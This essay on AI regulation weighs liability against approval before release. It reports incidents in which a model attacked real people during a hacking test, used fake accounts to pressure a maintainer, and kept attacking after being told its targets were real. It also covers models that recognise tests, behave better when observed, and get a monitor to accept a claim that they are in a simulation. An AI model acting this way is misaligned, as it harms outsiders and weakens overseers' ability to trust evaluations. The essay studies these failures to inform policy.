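Engineers can use the failure rates of a brake's parts to calculate how often the brake will fail, but nobody can do the same for a language model. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well, and no theory lets developers predict from those numbers what the model will do in a situation nobody has tried. Developers can forecast fairly well how average performance will improve with more training, but not whether a particular model will attack a stranger's software.

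When Anthropic investigated its own incidents in 2026, it had full access to the models, their training data and complete records of what they had done. The most worrying pattern was biased reasoning, in which a model interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue its task. Even with full access, Anthropic could not find a single root cause. Its researchers also examined the models' internal activity and found only weak signs that what Mythos 5 said about its situation sometimes differed from its internal state.

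The tools for examining a model's internals, which Narayanan and Kapoor hope will help expose deception, have not yet produced a theory. But researchers can restart a model in the middle of a task, change one fact, see whether it acts differently, and repeat this hundreds of times. Other accident investigators cannot, for example, rerun the last hour of a flight with the same pilot and a different warning light.

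Medicine also manages without complete theories. Doctors used lithium and general anaesthetics for decades before anyone had a good account of how they worked, and regulators accept controlled trials in place of an explanation. The lack of a theory is therefore a reason to rely on experiments, as medicine does, but not in itself a reason to hold AI to a stricter standard than medicine.

Experiments on AI are harder to generalise from than drug trials. Drug regulators mostly know which harms to look for, and Carpenter and Ezell add that these harms are often common enough to detect statistically. Regulators of frontier AI may not know what to look for, and its conditions of use are less predictable. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, "Sydney", behaved bizarrely in long conversations, and Narayanan and Kapoor infer that its developers had not expected conversations to last more than a few turns.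 A theory of the chatbot's behaviour would have covered long conversations even if nobody had thought to test them.

A developer that has no theory of how its model behaves needs a different kind of evidence, from a wider range of experiments, and a larger margin for error. Tests are then the main source of evidence, so it is more important that the model behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere.

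### A model that may recognise the test

Models can often tell a test from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts of tests and ordinary use from 61 datasets, and asked models how likely each was to come from a test. Given a random pair, one from a test and one from ordinary use, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as the likelier test 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the human comparison group and 50 per cent for guessing.

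That experiment asked models whether they were being tested, but later models have also raised the possibility unprompted. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that, in about 29 per cent of transcripts from the company's main behavioural tests, Claude Mythos Preview considered whether it was being tested. It did so more often in the situations most relevant to losing control of AI, such as attempts to shut the model down.

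Recognition matters only if the model then behaves differently, and the best evidence on that comes from the UK AI Security Institute's July test. The institute ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, each of which had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It left the internet on and the developers' hacking safeguards off to measure the most the models could do. In 10 of the runs, models took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs.

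In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. No one had told it to deceive anyone. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the exercise seem impossible to solve within the rules, but UK AISI found that the model sometimes behaved this way even when it had the instructions it needed.

During the attack, Mythos 5 described its targets as simulated people. If this was an honest mistake, telling the model that they were real should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) by returning the model to the point just before it submitted the code. They added up to 16 facts to its summary of the work so far, all indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise or that the internet was real. In fact, another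 AI system was simulating the internet, so nobody was at risk.

The added facts did not lower the attack rate. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Yet when they stopped a run and asked the model about the situation, about four added facts were enough for most of its answers to state that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the rules. Testing Mythos 5 only by asking it questions would have made its behavior look much better than it was.

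To see how common the behaviour was, the researchers then tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises. They counted the runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an attempted attack | What complicates the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Three quarters of the runs ended early because the model reached a length limit |
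| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | It rarely suspected a test of alignment |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | It suspected a test of alignment much more often |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | As for Opus 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | As for Opus 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Its usual reason for stopping was a practical obstacle, not the harm |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | It said in 24% of runs that the results it saw were fabricated |
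| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | It said so in 89% of runs |

The Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often, but their outputs mentioned far more often that they might be in a test of alignment. Mythos 5's outputs did so in only 2 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the newer models had become better behaved or better at recognising the test.

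Scores alone cannot show whether a model is less willing to attack or just suspects that it is being tested. Suppose a model attacks in half of the runs in which it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 98 runs out of 100, it will attack in 1 per cent of them, which is the same as Opus 5's score. In real work, where it might suspect nothing, it would attack half the time. A model that had become much less willing to attack could get the same score.

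Some of the improvement is probably real. Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning in a separate test. But in Anthropic's own re-creation of a Mythos 5 incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still took severely harmful actions about 30 per cent of the time, compared with about 80 per cent for Mythos 5. The same two models had attacked in at most 1 per cent of the institute's exercises. These figures don't contradict each other, because the exercises differed and Anthropic's version had no permitted way to solve the task. But a regulator who saw only one set of results would get a very different impression from one who saw only the other.

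Recognising a test can also distort results in the opposite direction. A model that thinks its environment is simulated may do things it would not do to real people, so a test could overstate the danger. Anthropic's newer models took harmful actions only after correctly saying that their environment was simulated. But Mythos 5 had also said that the real internet was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model suspects a test.

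Anthropic also found that Mythos 5 was more likely to acknowledge possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. This is more direct evidence that a model's behaviour can depend on cues about who is watching, because the researchers changed those cues themselves.

An AI model may behave better when it is being observed. Other regulated products rarely have this problem, but Volkswagen's diesel cars did. The company installed software that detected official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. More laboratory tests would not have exposed the discrepancy, which researchers noticed by driving the cars with measuring equipment on board. The EU has since added similar road tests to its rules. Because Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software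 to cheat, investigators could find the code and the people responsible. An AI model's tendency to behave better under observation may come out of training without anyone having intended it.

Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that developers can use better detection tools and defences outside the model. Both had some success in 2026. A person stopped the worst attack in the institute's test, and Anthropic found that its new monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught the behaviour seen in its incidents. But a monitor that reviewed the models' reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. Anthropic's checks before release also had not revealed misalignment this severe.

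A developer can still provide useful evidence about such a model by monitoring real use, studying the model's internals, or showing that the controls on it would work even if it tried to get around them. Requiring ten times as many tests of the old kind would provide much less useful evidence.

### The same flaw in every copy

Copies of a model might make the same error of judgement at the same time, unlike surgeons. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional target of an exercise in four separate runs, because the two had similar names, and attacked the company each time. One copy's misconduct can also make another's easier. In the institute's test, an agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

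The average failure rate does not capture the danger of many AI systems failing at once. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use an AI system that fails on one day in 1,000. If the systems fail independently, about one fails on a typical day, and the chance that ten or more fail on the same day is less than 1 in a million. If they all run the same model and the same event triggers its flaw everywhere, all 1,000 fail together once every 1,000 days on average. Both cases average one failure a day, but in the second, patients cannot go to a neighbouring hospital instead.

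Mass-produced goods can also have the same flaw in every copy. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people, after the same software repeatedly pushed their noses down. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. An AI model is closer to the Windows example, since a company can update every copy within hours. The company can also fix a flaw that quickly, except in copies that people have downloaded and run themselves.

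Narayanan and Kapoor accept that an agent in control of almost every consumer device could cause a catastrophic loss of data, but they see this as a reason to avoid depending on one company. They warn that licensing would leave fewer models in use, so each flaw would be more widespread. They cite the worms that infected Microsoft Windows in the 2000s as a precedent.

This is a good objection to a standard so expensive that only two or three companies could meet it, but not to every requirement. A developer could release a model to 1 per cent of its users first, show that it can withdraw the model quickly, and tell hospitals or banks which other systems run on it. A small company could do most of this. Gradual release would miss a flaw that only a rare event triggers, so the most critical users might also need a backup built on a different model. Shared flaws mainly call for a different kind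 of evidence, about how the model is spread and how fast the company can stop it.

### Danger before release

Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay argued that AI's risks come mainly from deployment, so the speed of development matters less. Collman and colleagues, by contrast, criticised Anthropic's March 2025 policy because it set standards for deploying models and keeping them secure but none for training or developing them, although the company knew that training could itself be dangerous.

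The events of 2026 support the critics of a release-only view. The attack on Hugging Face, the institute's incident and all four incidents in Anthropic's September assessment began during tests, not customer use. One of Anthropic's four involved a research model for internal use, which stopped its attack after identifying the systems it had entered as real. But when the company replayed the episode, the model usually continued the attack.

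Outsiders may not hear of such events for months, and sometimes the company doesn't know either. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't discover this until August. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed the incident. A later search of 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

In the long run, developers' internal use of AI could matter more than tests, since AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies. A model that worked against its developer could weaken the safety research meant to detect it. The evidence so far is fairly reassuring. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* tested four frontier models as coding assistants in a simulated AI company and found no confirmed sabotage. However, those tests have the usual limits, and the models in the July incident were newer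 and more capable than the ones tested.

Many kinds of regulated work are dangerous before there is a product. In 2007, foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a research site at Pirbright in England and infected cattle on nearby farms. American laboratories must register with the government before possessing certain pathogens, even if they never intend to sell anything. The FDA starts checking a drug before the first human trial, because the trial itself can hurt people.

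A rule that applies only at release would miss all this and could even backfire. A company that couldn't show its best model was safe enough to sell might keep it in-house and use it for longer to write code and train its successor. The rule would protect the public from misuse of that model, but not from an agent that escaped the company's control.

The clearest reason to require evidence earlier is that AI models can pose risks before release, and much of that evidence is easy to obtain. Anthropic thinks its incidents would not have happened if the test systems had been cut off from the internet, as the company had intended. Britain's institute had deliberately left its connection on and was too slow to reconsider as models improved. An inspector can check a network connection without knowing anything about a model's goals. The case for stricter rules therefore supports the same requirement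 here as the normal-technology view, which prefers defences outside the model.

### What matters without superintelligence

Only the claim of unbounded harm depends heavily on what one expects of future AI. People who expect superintelligence within a few years will think this claim outweighs everything else, while those who think superintelligence is impossible or a century away can disregard most of it. They still can't disregard the fact that nobody can recall an open-weight model once it has been released.

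The other five features are already present in existing models. Test recognition and danger before release are the strongest reasons to treat AI differently. If a model recognises tests, passing them is less reason to trust it, and if it can do damage during testing, the first check needs to come before release. The absence of a theory makes test recognition a bigger problem, because there is no independent calculation to rely on instead. Lack of consent and shared flaws are common among regulated products, so they are good reasons to treat AI like a reactor or an airliner rather than a phone game, but not to treat it more strictly than a reactor or an airliner.

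None of this applies to AI in general. A spam filter, for example, doesn't recognise tests or attack software projects. The features appear together in models that can work alone for hours, use computers and find security flaws. Testers can already measure those abilities. Dean Ball objects that nobody can define superintelligence well enough to regulate it. A law could partly answer him by leaving the word out and applying to models with those abilities, starting when a company first gives one a network connection.

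## Should the evidence be due before release or after harm?

A government could identify the most dangerous models and still let developers release them without providing evidence first, as long as they pay for any damage afterwards. Most activities work this way. For example, nobody needs a permit to keep an old tree in the garden, but an owner who ignores a rotten branch may have to pay for repairs if it falls on a neighbour's roof.

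In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), the economist Steven Shavell set out four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: whether private parties or officials know more about the risk, whether those who cause harm could pay for it, whether the victims would sue, and how much each system costs to run. Liability works well for a tree branch that could fall on a neighbor's roof, because the tree's owner can see the branch, can probably afford to replace the roof, and lives next door to the person who would sue. It works badly for a factory whose waste gives people cancer 30 years later, when they can't trace the cause and the factory may have closed. Shavell thought the law broadly follows this pattern, with heavy regulation of activities that seriously endanger health or the environment.

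### How liability makes companies careful

In the basic model of Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2008), a company spends *x* on precautions, which leaves a probability *p*(*x*) of an accident that does harm *h*. The best level of precaution minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*,

the cost of the precautions plus the expected harm. A company that has to pay for all the harm it causes bears exactly this cost. It therefore has reason to choose the best precautions even if no official knows what they are.

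This rule is called strict liability, and courts reserve it mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives. In most other cases the victim has to show negligence, meaning the company took less care than it should have. A careful company then pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it may do too much of a risky activity. Courts also find it hard to judge whether a company took enough care in some decisions, such as how much research to do. They could ask whether an AI developer skipped a standard test, but would struggle to decide whether it should have spent another year inventing a better one. Under current American law, victims also can't win by arguing that the developer should never have built the model, according to *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, a summary of work by the law professor Gabriel Weil.

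Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, calls for strict liability for AI developers. Weil's main argument is that other people bear much of the risk when a company trains or releases a model, and liability would make the company bear the cost of that risk. Weil adds that developers know more about their models than any agency does, so an agency would make some rules too strict and others too lax. No rules it could write today, short of a ban, would make an arbitrarily capable model safe. Developers who expected to pay for harm would have a reason to look for new safety methods, whereas a negligence standard requires them only to use established ones.

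But developers don't always know more. Anthropic took seven months to discover that one of its models had broken into other organisations' systems. Governments know more than AI companies about some dangers, such as how terrorists might make a biological weapon, and keep much of that knowledge secret. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell considers a case in which the regulator knows something about the risk that companies don't. Companies that underestimate the danger then take too little care, even if they expect to pay for all the harm.

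### A company too small for the harm

Liability also weakens when the harm exceeds what the company owns. If *y* is the value of its assets and *q* is the chance that victims sue, a company that thinks only about money will minimise

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*).

The last term is whichever is smaller, the harm or the company's assets. Imagine a company worth $100 billion whose new model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. Its expected harm is

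1/100 × $10 trillion = $100 billion.

Even if the victims are certain to sue, the company can't lose more than it has, so its expected liability is

1/100 × $100 billion = $1 billion.

Society would gain from any precaution that removed this risk for less than $100 billion, but the company would save money only if the precaution cost less than $1 billion. The company has even less incentive to take precautions that only limit the damage. Halving the harm to $5 trillion would be worth $50 billion to everyone else and nothing to the company, which would be bankrupt either way. Weil makes the same point in the magazine Noema about an AI system that kills a million people. Once the damages would bankrupt the company and exhaust its insurance, it has no financial reason to care whether the harm gets larger.

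A company worth ten times as much would still expect to pay only a tenth of the harm. It could probably pay even less, since an AI company's share price depends largely on future profits, which a catastrophe could wipe out. Executives have other reasons to avoid a catastrophe, including their own survival, but those don't depend on liability.

The chance of a lawsuit matters for smaller harms too. If victims sue in only a quarter of cases, a court can restore the company's incentive to prevent harm by awarding four times the damage. This fails if the larger award bankrupts the company. It also requires someone to estimate how often victims fail to sue, which AI could make difficult. A hospital may never learn which model a hacker used, and the developer has no record if the model ran on the hacker's own computer. An agent running on the developer's servers does leave a record, but the victim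 may need a court order to see it.

Lawsuits are expensive. Shavell cites estimates that the legal system spends a dollar or more for every dollar victims receive. But it spends that money only when harm has occurred, while an approval agency has to examine every model, including the harmless ones. Liability will usually be cheaper for rare, modest harms with an obvious culprit.

### Reports, recalls and insurance

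Other ex post rules can fill some of these gaps. Mandatory incident reports are useful even when nobody has grounds to sue. The open-source volunteer who refused malicious code from Mythos 5 suffered little damage that a court could compensate, so the prospect of a lawsuit would have given anyone little reason to investigate. A report lets other developers look for the same behaviour in their own models. A recall stops further harm only if the company still controls the copies of the model.

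Liability insurance can make a company careful before it has caused any harm. An insurer that can see how careful the company is will charge *p*(*x*)*h* for full cover, so each useful precaution lowers the premium. If the insurer can't see this, full cover gives the company less reason to be careful, so insurers usually cover only part of the loss.

Weil proposes making developers buy more insurance the more dangerous their models' abilities are. A developer that could neither persuade an insurer to cover it nor raise enough capital to cover itself couldn't release the model. Weil admits that this is partly ex ante regulation. It puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the FDA does, but an insurer judges the evidence. The insurer would have the same poor evidence as a regulator. It would also lose at most the amount of the policy, so it too would have little reason to consider the worst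 outcomes.

### Charging for near misses

Some catastrophes would cause more harm than anyone could pay for, so Weil proposes charging developers when something smaller goes wrong. In his example, a company uses an AI system to run a trial of a risky drug. The system can't find enough willing patients, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred patients suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total.

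The jury also concludes that using such a system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is

1/500 × $1 trillion = $2 billion.

Weil would have the court add $2 billion in punitive damages, or $20 million for each patient. The company would then pay, while it still had the money, for the catastrophe it risked.

The amount is right only if every company that takes such a risk ends up in court. If only one in ten does, the average payment is $200 million for a risk worth $2 billion, so the court would have to award $20 billion. As near misses become rarer, the award has to grow, until it exceeds what the company can pay. Weil accepts that the scheme works poorly if near misses are rare. Companies might also learn to prevent small incidents without reducing the chance of a large one, so he would make punitive damages depend heavily on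 how closely the two are connected.

American law would have to change as well. Courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. Weil's award is 200 times the compensation. Courts also have no precedent for basing damages on a disaster that didn't happen.

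The jury would need to estimate the risk of catastrophe. After reading Anthropic's internal report, METR's reviewers could say only that it was low. Weil replies that a regulator has to make the same estimate earlier and with less evidence, since no system has failed yet. This is a good reply to people who want regulators to set a numerical limit on catastrophic risk. It doesn't apply to simple precautions such as disconnecting a test from the internet, which a regulator can require without calculating any probabilities.

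### The fight over Illinois SB 3444

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill known as SB 3444, would move the law in the opposite direction. A developer would not be liable for a "critical harm" unless it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A critical harm means at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, that a frontier model brings about either by helping someone create or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by doing something on its own that would be a crime if a person did it.

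To qualify for this protection, the developer would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it before release, and publish a summary of its test results. It could skip these steps for a model it didn't expect to differ materially from one it had already evaluated. The bill doesn't limit how much risk may remain or assign the burden of proving recklessness.

Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. OpenAI said this approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and backed a rival bill, SB 3261, that would require published safety plans and incident reports and make developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Anat Lior, a law professor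 at Drexel University, told Munis that the law on highly dangerous activities doesn't usually consider the defendant's state of mind, and that intent would be very hard to prove in an AI case.

The economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer make a theoretical case for a bargain of this kind. An innovation may benefit society much more than it benefits the company behind it, and fear of lawsuits may discourage the company too much. The government can sometimes do better by gathering information about a company's risks in advance, using it to set safety standards, and protecting companies that comply from some or all liability. SB 3444 offers the protection but has no such standard, because each developer writes its own protocol and nobody outside the company has to judge whether it is good enough.

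SB 3444 would also remove liability where it can deter carelessness. A company worth $100 billion could pay for a $1 billion accident, so the threat of liability should make it more careful. For harms between $1 billion and $100 billion, the bill would leave victims uncompensated unless the developer had been at least reckless. The Illinois Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee in May (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). In July the governor signed a different bill, SB 315, which requires leading developers to have independent auditors check each year whether they follow their own safety frameworks (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026).

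### What the lawsuits have achieved

Families have meanwhile been suing under existing law. In 2024 a mother in Florida sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had confided in ChatGPT sued OpenAI over his suicide. Both companies added protections for minors, and in November 2025 Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its bots.

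These cases illustrate what Shavell sees as the main advantage of liability, that it uses what victims know. The families identified a danger that no regulator was testing for. But Character.AI made its change 21 months after the boy in Florida died, and other children used the bots in the meantime.

Public authorities can sue too. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general accused OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe when it was not, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI says it has built industry-leading protections for young people.

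Two days before that suit, Character.AI announced its bankruptcy. The company was once valued at over $1 billion, but in December it said that the winning bid for its platform was a little over $32 million. The lawsuits may not have caused the bankruptcy, but anyone with an unpaid claim against a bankrupt company generally has to share what is left with its other creditors, so an AI company can be too small to pay even for harm to individual families. OpenAI is far larger, so the threat of paying for harm of this kind should affect it more.

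### Preparing to absorb the harm

Marchant and Stevens (2017), in *Resilience*, define resilience as a system's capacity to recover after harm has occurred. Resilience doesn't require anyone to identify who caused the harm. Marchant and Stevens recommend resilience for new technologies because nobody can list the risks in advance. Even in toxicology, the models that predict the effects of common chemicals fail for most nanomaterials, whose toxicity also depends on their size and surface.

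Marchant and Stevens discuss measures that change how governments decide, such as laws that expire unless lawmakers renew them and continued monitoring of products on sale, and others that limit the damage, such as backup systems, stockpiles and kill switches. These measures take effect after harm, but somebody has to prepare them beforehand. Marchant and Stevens would combine resilience with liability, risk analysis and precaution, and they accept that the case for precaution is much stronger when the likely harm is serious and irreversible.

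In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor apply the idea of resilience to hacking. When worms spread across the early internet, companies improved browsers and operating systems, paid people to report flaws, and released fixes faster. Governments didn't restrict computers. For years, freely available programs have found software flaws far faster than people can, and defenders have benefited because they know their own systems better than attackers do. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the transition was painful, when teenagers could take down major websites, and they expect AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk.

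They recommend a similar approach to biological weapons. An attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials. These controls could offset the effect of AI. Suppose an attacker has a 1 in 10 chance of finding usable instructions, a 1 in 2 chance of getting the materials and a 1 in 10 chance of carrying out the work. The overall chance of success is 1 in 200. If AI guarantees usable instructions, that chance rises to 1 in 20. Screening that cuts the chance of getting the materials to 1 in 20 brings the overall chance back to 1 in 200, whichever model the attacker used. If AI also improves the attacker's practical skill, screening will have to be even better.

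Narayanan and Kapoor consider it an advantage that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies, but by Shavell's reasoning this is also a weakness. If hospitals and taxpayers pay for the defences, a developer deciding when to release a model has no financial reason to consider what its decision costs them.

Resilience also takes longer to build than a model takes to spread. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the American government's slow progress to the number of agencies, legislators and local bodies that have to cooperate. Restricting a few companies is easier, but they estimate that it delays the wide availability of similar abilities by a few months at most. The delay helps if defenders use it to repair their systems, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor can support testing before release and still see resilience as the main defence.

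### Where drug-style approval fits badly

The case for requiring evidence before release is strongest for harms too large for any company to pay for or any society to absorb. That doesn't mean AI needs an equivalent of the FDA. Carpenter and Ezell examined what makes drug approval work and found that frontier AI doesn't yet meet several of those conditions.

A regulator has to know what it is approving, which is harder with an AI model than with a drug. A pill contains the same molecule in every pharmacy, so doctors can pool evidence from thousands of patients. But a customer can retrain an AI model on new data or connect it to tools that let it act on its own, and either change can alter the risk. The regulator would have to decide which changes create a new product. Requiring approval for every change would overwhelm it, but requiring none would let developers get a safer version approved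 and leave customers to restore the dangerous abilities. The business that makes the change may also know too little about the underlying model to test it properly.

Regulators also can't list everything that might go wrong with a frontier model, let alone assign probabilities. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the financial stress tests before 2008, which tested whether institutions could survive a crisis but didn't include a large enough fall in house prices. People tend to assume the worst event they remember is the worst that can happen. Carpenter and Ezell also warn against the opposite mistake of choosing the strictest rule because somebody can imagine the end of the world.

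Finally, AI can cause harm beyond the regulator's control. A drug that fails its trials stays off the market, but thieves could copy an unreleased model and use it. Developers might also move to a country with weaker rules and release a model there that harms people elsewhere. Common international rules therefore matter more for AI than for drugs. Enforcement could be easier in one respect, because training a frontier model takes so much computing power that the companies supplying it may notice.

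None of this makes approval impossible, as Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge. American drug regulation developed in stages. The 1906 law let officials inspect medicines and remove them from the market but not block their release, and stronger powers came as trial methods improved. Regulators could likewise learn what to measure from lighter AI rules, such as registration and incident reporting. In an earlier draft, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Carpenter (2024) suggested that AI policies may be easier to reverse than others, so a government could try parts of an approval system without committing itself to all of it. But the worst accident could happen while regulators are still learning.

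A government could therefore adopt the FDA's powers to stop a product at each stage of testing and to demand more studies afterwards, without requiring a large application for every version of every model.

### The cost of waiting

Approval delays useful products as well as dangerous ones. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* cites estimates of thousands of American deaths a year from slow approval of beta blockers (heart drugs such as propranolol), and tens of thousands a decade from FDA delays in general. Officials have reason to be too cautious, because they take the blame if an approved drug kills someone, but nobody can name the people who died waiting for one.

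The figure for beta blockers is plausible. In a large American trial that ended in 1981, 9.8 per cent of heart attack survivors on a placebo died within about two years, compared with 7.2 per cent of those on propranolol. At that rate, treating 300,000 survivors would prevent about 7,800 deaths.

But the result was not available in 1968. Earlier trials had been mixed, and a regulator who approved beta blockers for this use in the 1970s would have been partly guessing. One of the promising early trials used practolol, a beta blocker already on sale in Britain. Practolol turned out to damage some patients' eyes and the lining of their abdomens. Its maker withdrew it from general use in 1975, and it never reached the American market.

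The FDA approved two other heart drugs, encainide and flecainide, because they suppressed irregular heartbeats, without evidence that they helped people live longer. Doctors gave them to heart attack survivors, expecting them to prevent deaths. The drugs turned out to increase deaths when researchers ran a controlled trial in the late 1980s, in which 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo.

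In *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* (1985), an article in the libertarian Cato Institute's journal, Dale Gieringer estimated that FDA delays caused between 21,000 and 120,000 deaths a decade, and that the agency's extra caution prevented about 5,000 to 10,000 casualties. This is a serious argument for faster approval. However, Gieringer compared the United States with countries that also had drug regulators, so his figures don't show what would happen with no review before sale.

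Critics of AI approval point out that a drug typically takes 10 to 15 years from discovery to registration, while a model may be obsolete in 10 to 15 months. Most of a drug's time goes on research and trials, so the comparison exaggerates how long an AI review would need to take. But even a three-month review would take up a quarter of the life of a model that lasts a year. During those months, users would go without the new model's improvements over the one they already have. That loss may be small for someone drafting letters and large for a hospital that needs the new model to find flaws in its own software.

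### Small companies and free speech

Requiring approval may also protect large companies from competition, because they can afford lawyers and delays that a start-up or university laboratory can't. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by exempting small developers. SB 315 requires audits only from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Such an exemption is reasonable only if small developers can't build equally dangerous models.

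Liability doesn't avoid the problem either. A start-up with few assets has less to lose from a lawsuit than a large company, so it may take more risks. If the law requires it to buy insurance to correct this, it faces an upfront cost much like the cost of approval.

The free speech objection applies more specifically to approval. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, requiring official permission before someone may speak, and critics argue that licensing a system that produces text comes close to this. In 1999 a federal appeals panel struck down the licensing of encryption software partly on these grounds, but the court later withdrew the opinion for a rehearing that never took place. Courts have not settled how far the argument extends to chatbots. In 2025 the judge in the Florida case against Character.AI declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output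 as protected speech.

The objection is strongest against a rule that controls what a model may tell people. It is much weaker against a rule that requires a secure test environment, or one that limits an agent's ability to enter other people's computers, since breaking into a computer is still an intrusion even if the agent leaves a message there.

### Which harms suit which timing

In Shavell's model, it is usually best to use liability and regulation together. Regulation sets a minimum level of care, and liability gives the companies with the riskiest products a reason to exceed it. The minimum can therefore be lower than it would be under regulation alone. But when the harm is so large compared with a company's assets that liability has little effect, the company will take enough care only if regulation requires it.

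| Harm | Would the developer pay? | When the evidence should be due |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives a customer bad tax advice | Usually, because the customer has a record and the loss is limited | After harm |
| A companion chatbot worsens a teenager's depression | Sometimes, but too late for the first victims | Basic tests before release; incident reports and liability afterwards |
| An agent escapes from a test and attacks another company | Yes, if the victim can trace the attack | Before the agent gets a network connection, with liability afterwards |
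| Criminals use a model to attack hospitals | Rarely, because few victims can identify the model | Before general release, so that defenders have time to prepare |
| A model helps someone start an epidemic | No, because the harm would exceed the company's assets | Before anyone outside the company can use the dangerous ability |

Staged release lets a developer provide the evidence in steps. Before connecting a model to the internet, the developer would show that its test environment is secure. Before giving outsiders access, it would show what the model can do in areas such as hacking and biology, and what its safeguards prevent. It would then give access to a small group of users, ideally including the people who defend hospitals and software. Even critics of requiring approval support early access for defenders. Before releasing the model to everyone else, the developer would monitor this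 group and show that it could withdraw the model quickly.

A small release can reveal failures that testing missed. Suppose a model does something harmful once in ten million sessions. A developer that ran three million representative tests would have a 74 per cent chance of seeing no failures. If it then released the model to all users, who ran a billion sessions a day, about 1,000 failures would follow in ten days. Releasing it to 1 per cent of users first would produce about ten failures in the same time, enough for a careful developer to notice the problem before releasing the model to everyone.

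Missing evidence also does less harm under staged release. A developer that can't satisfy the regulator keeps the model at the stage it has reached, where some people already benefit from it and more evidence can accumulate, whereas a single approval decision would require the developer to withhold it from everyone.

The method fails if the first serious failure is a catastrophe, or if the model behaves well until it has more users or more power. Strong evidence about the most dangerous abilities is therefore still needed before outsiders get access. Publishing a model's weights also has to be the last step.

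Regulators would need the power to stop a release at each stage, because promises to provide evidence later are easy to neglect. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, the manufacturers had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to carry out further studies. The drugs were already on sale, so the companies had much less to gain from finishing the work.

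## What would a tolerable-risk rule ask of an AI developer?

A regulator that can stop a release at each stage needs a rule for deciding when the remaining risk is low enough. British safety law requires a company to make each risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). This rule allows some risk to remain, so a developer could satisfy it without proving that its model is aligned, but the developer would have to justify the remaining risk.

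### A collapse in a coal mine

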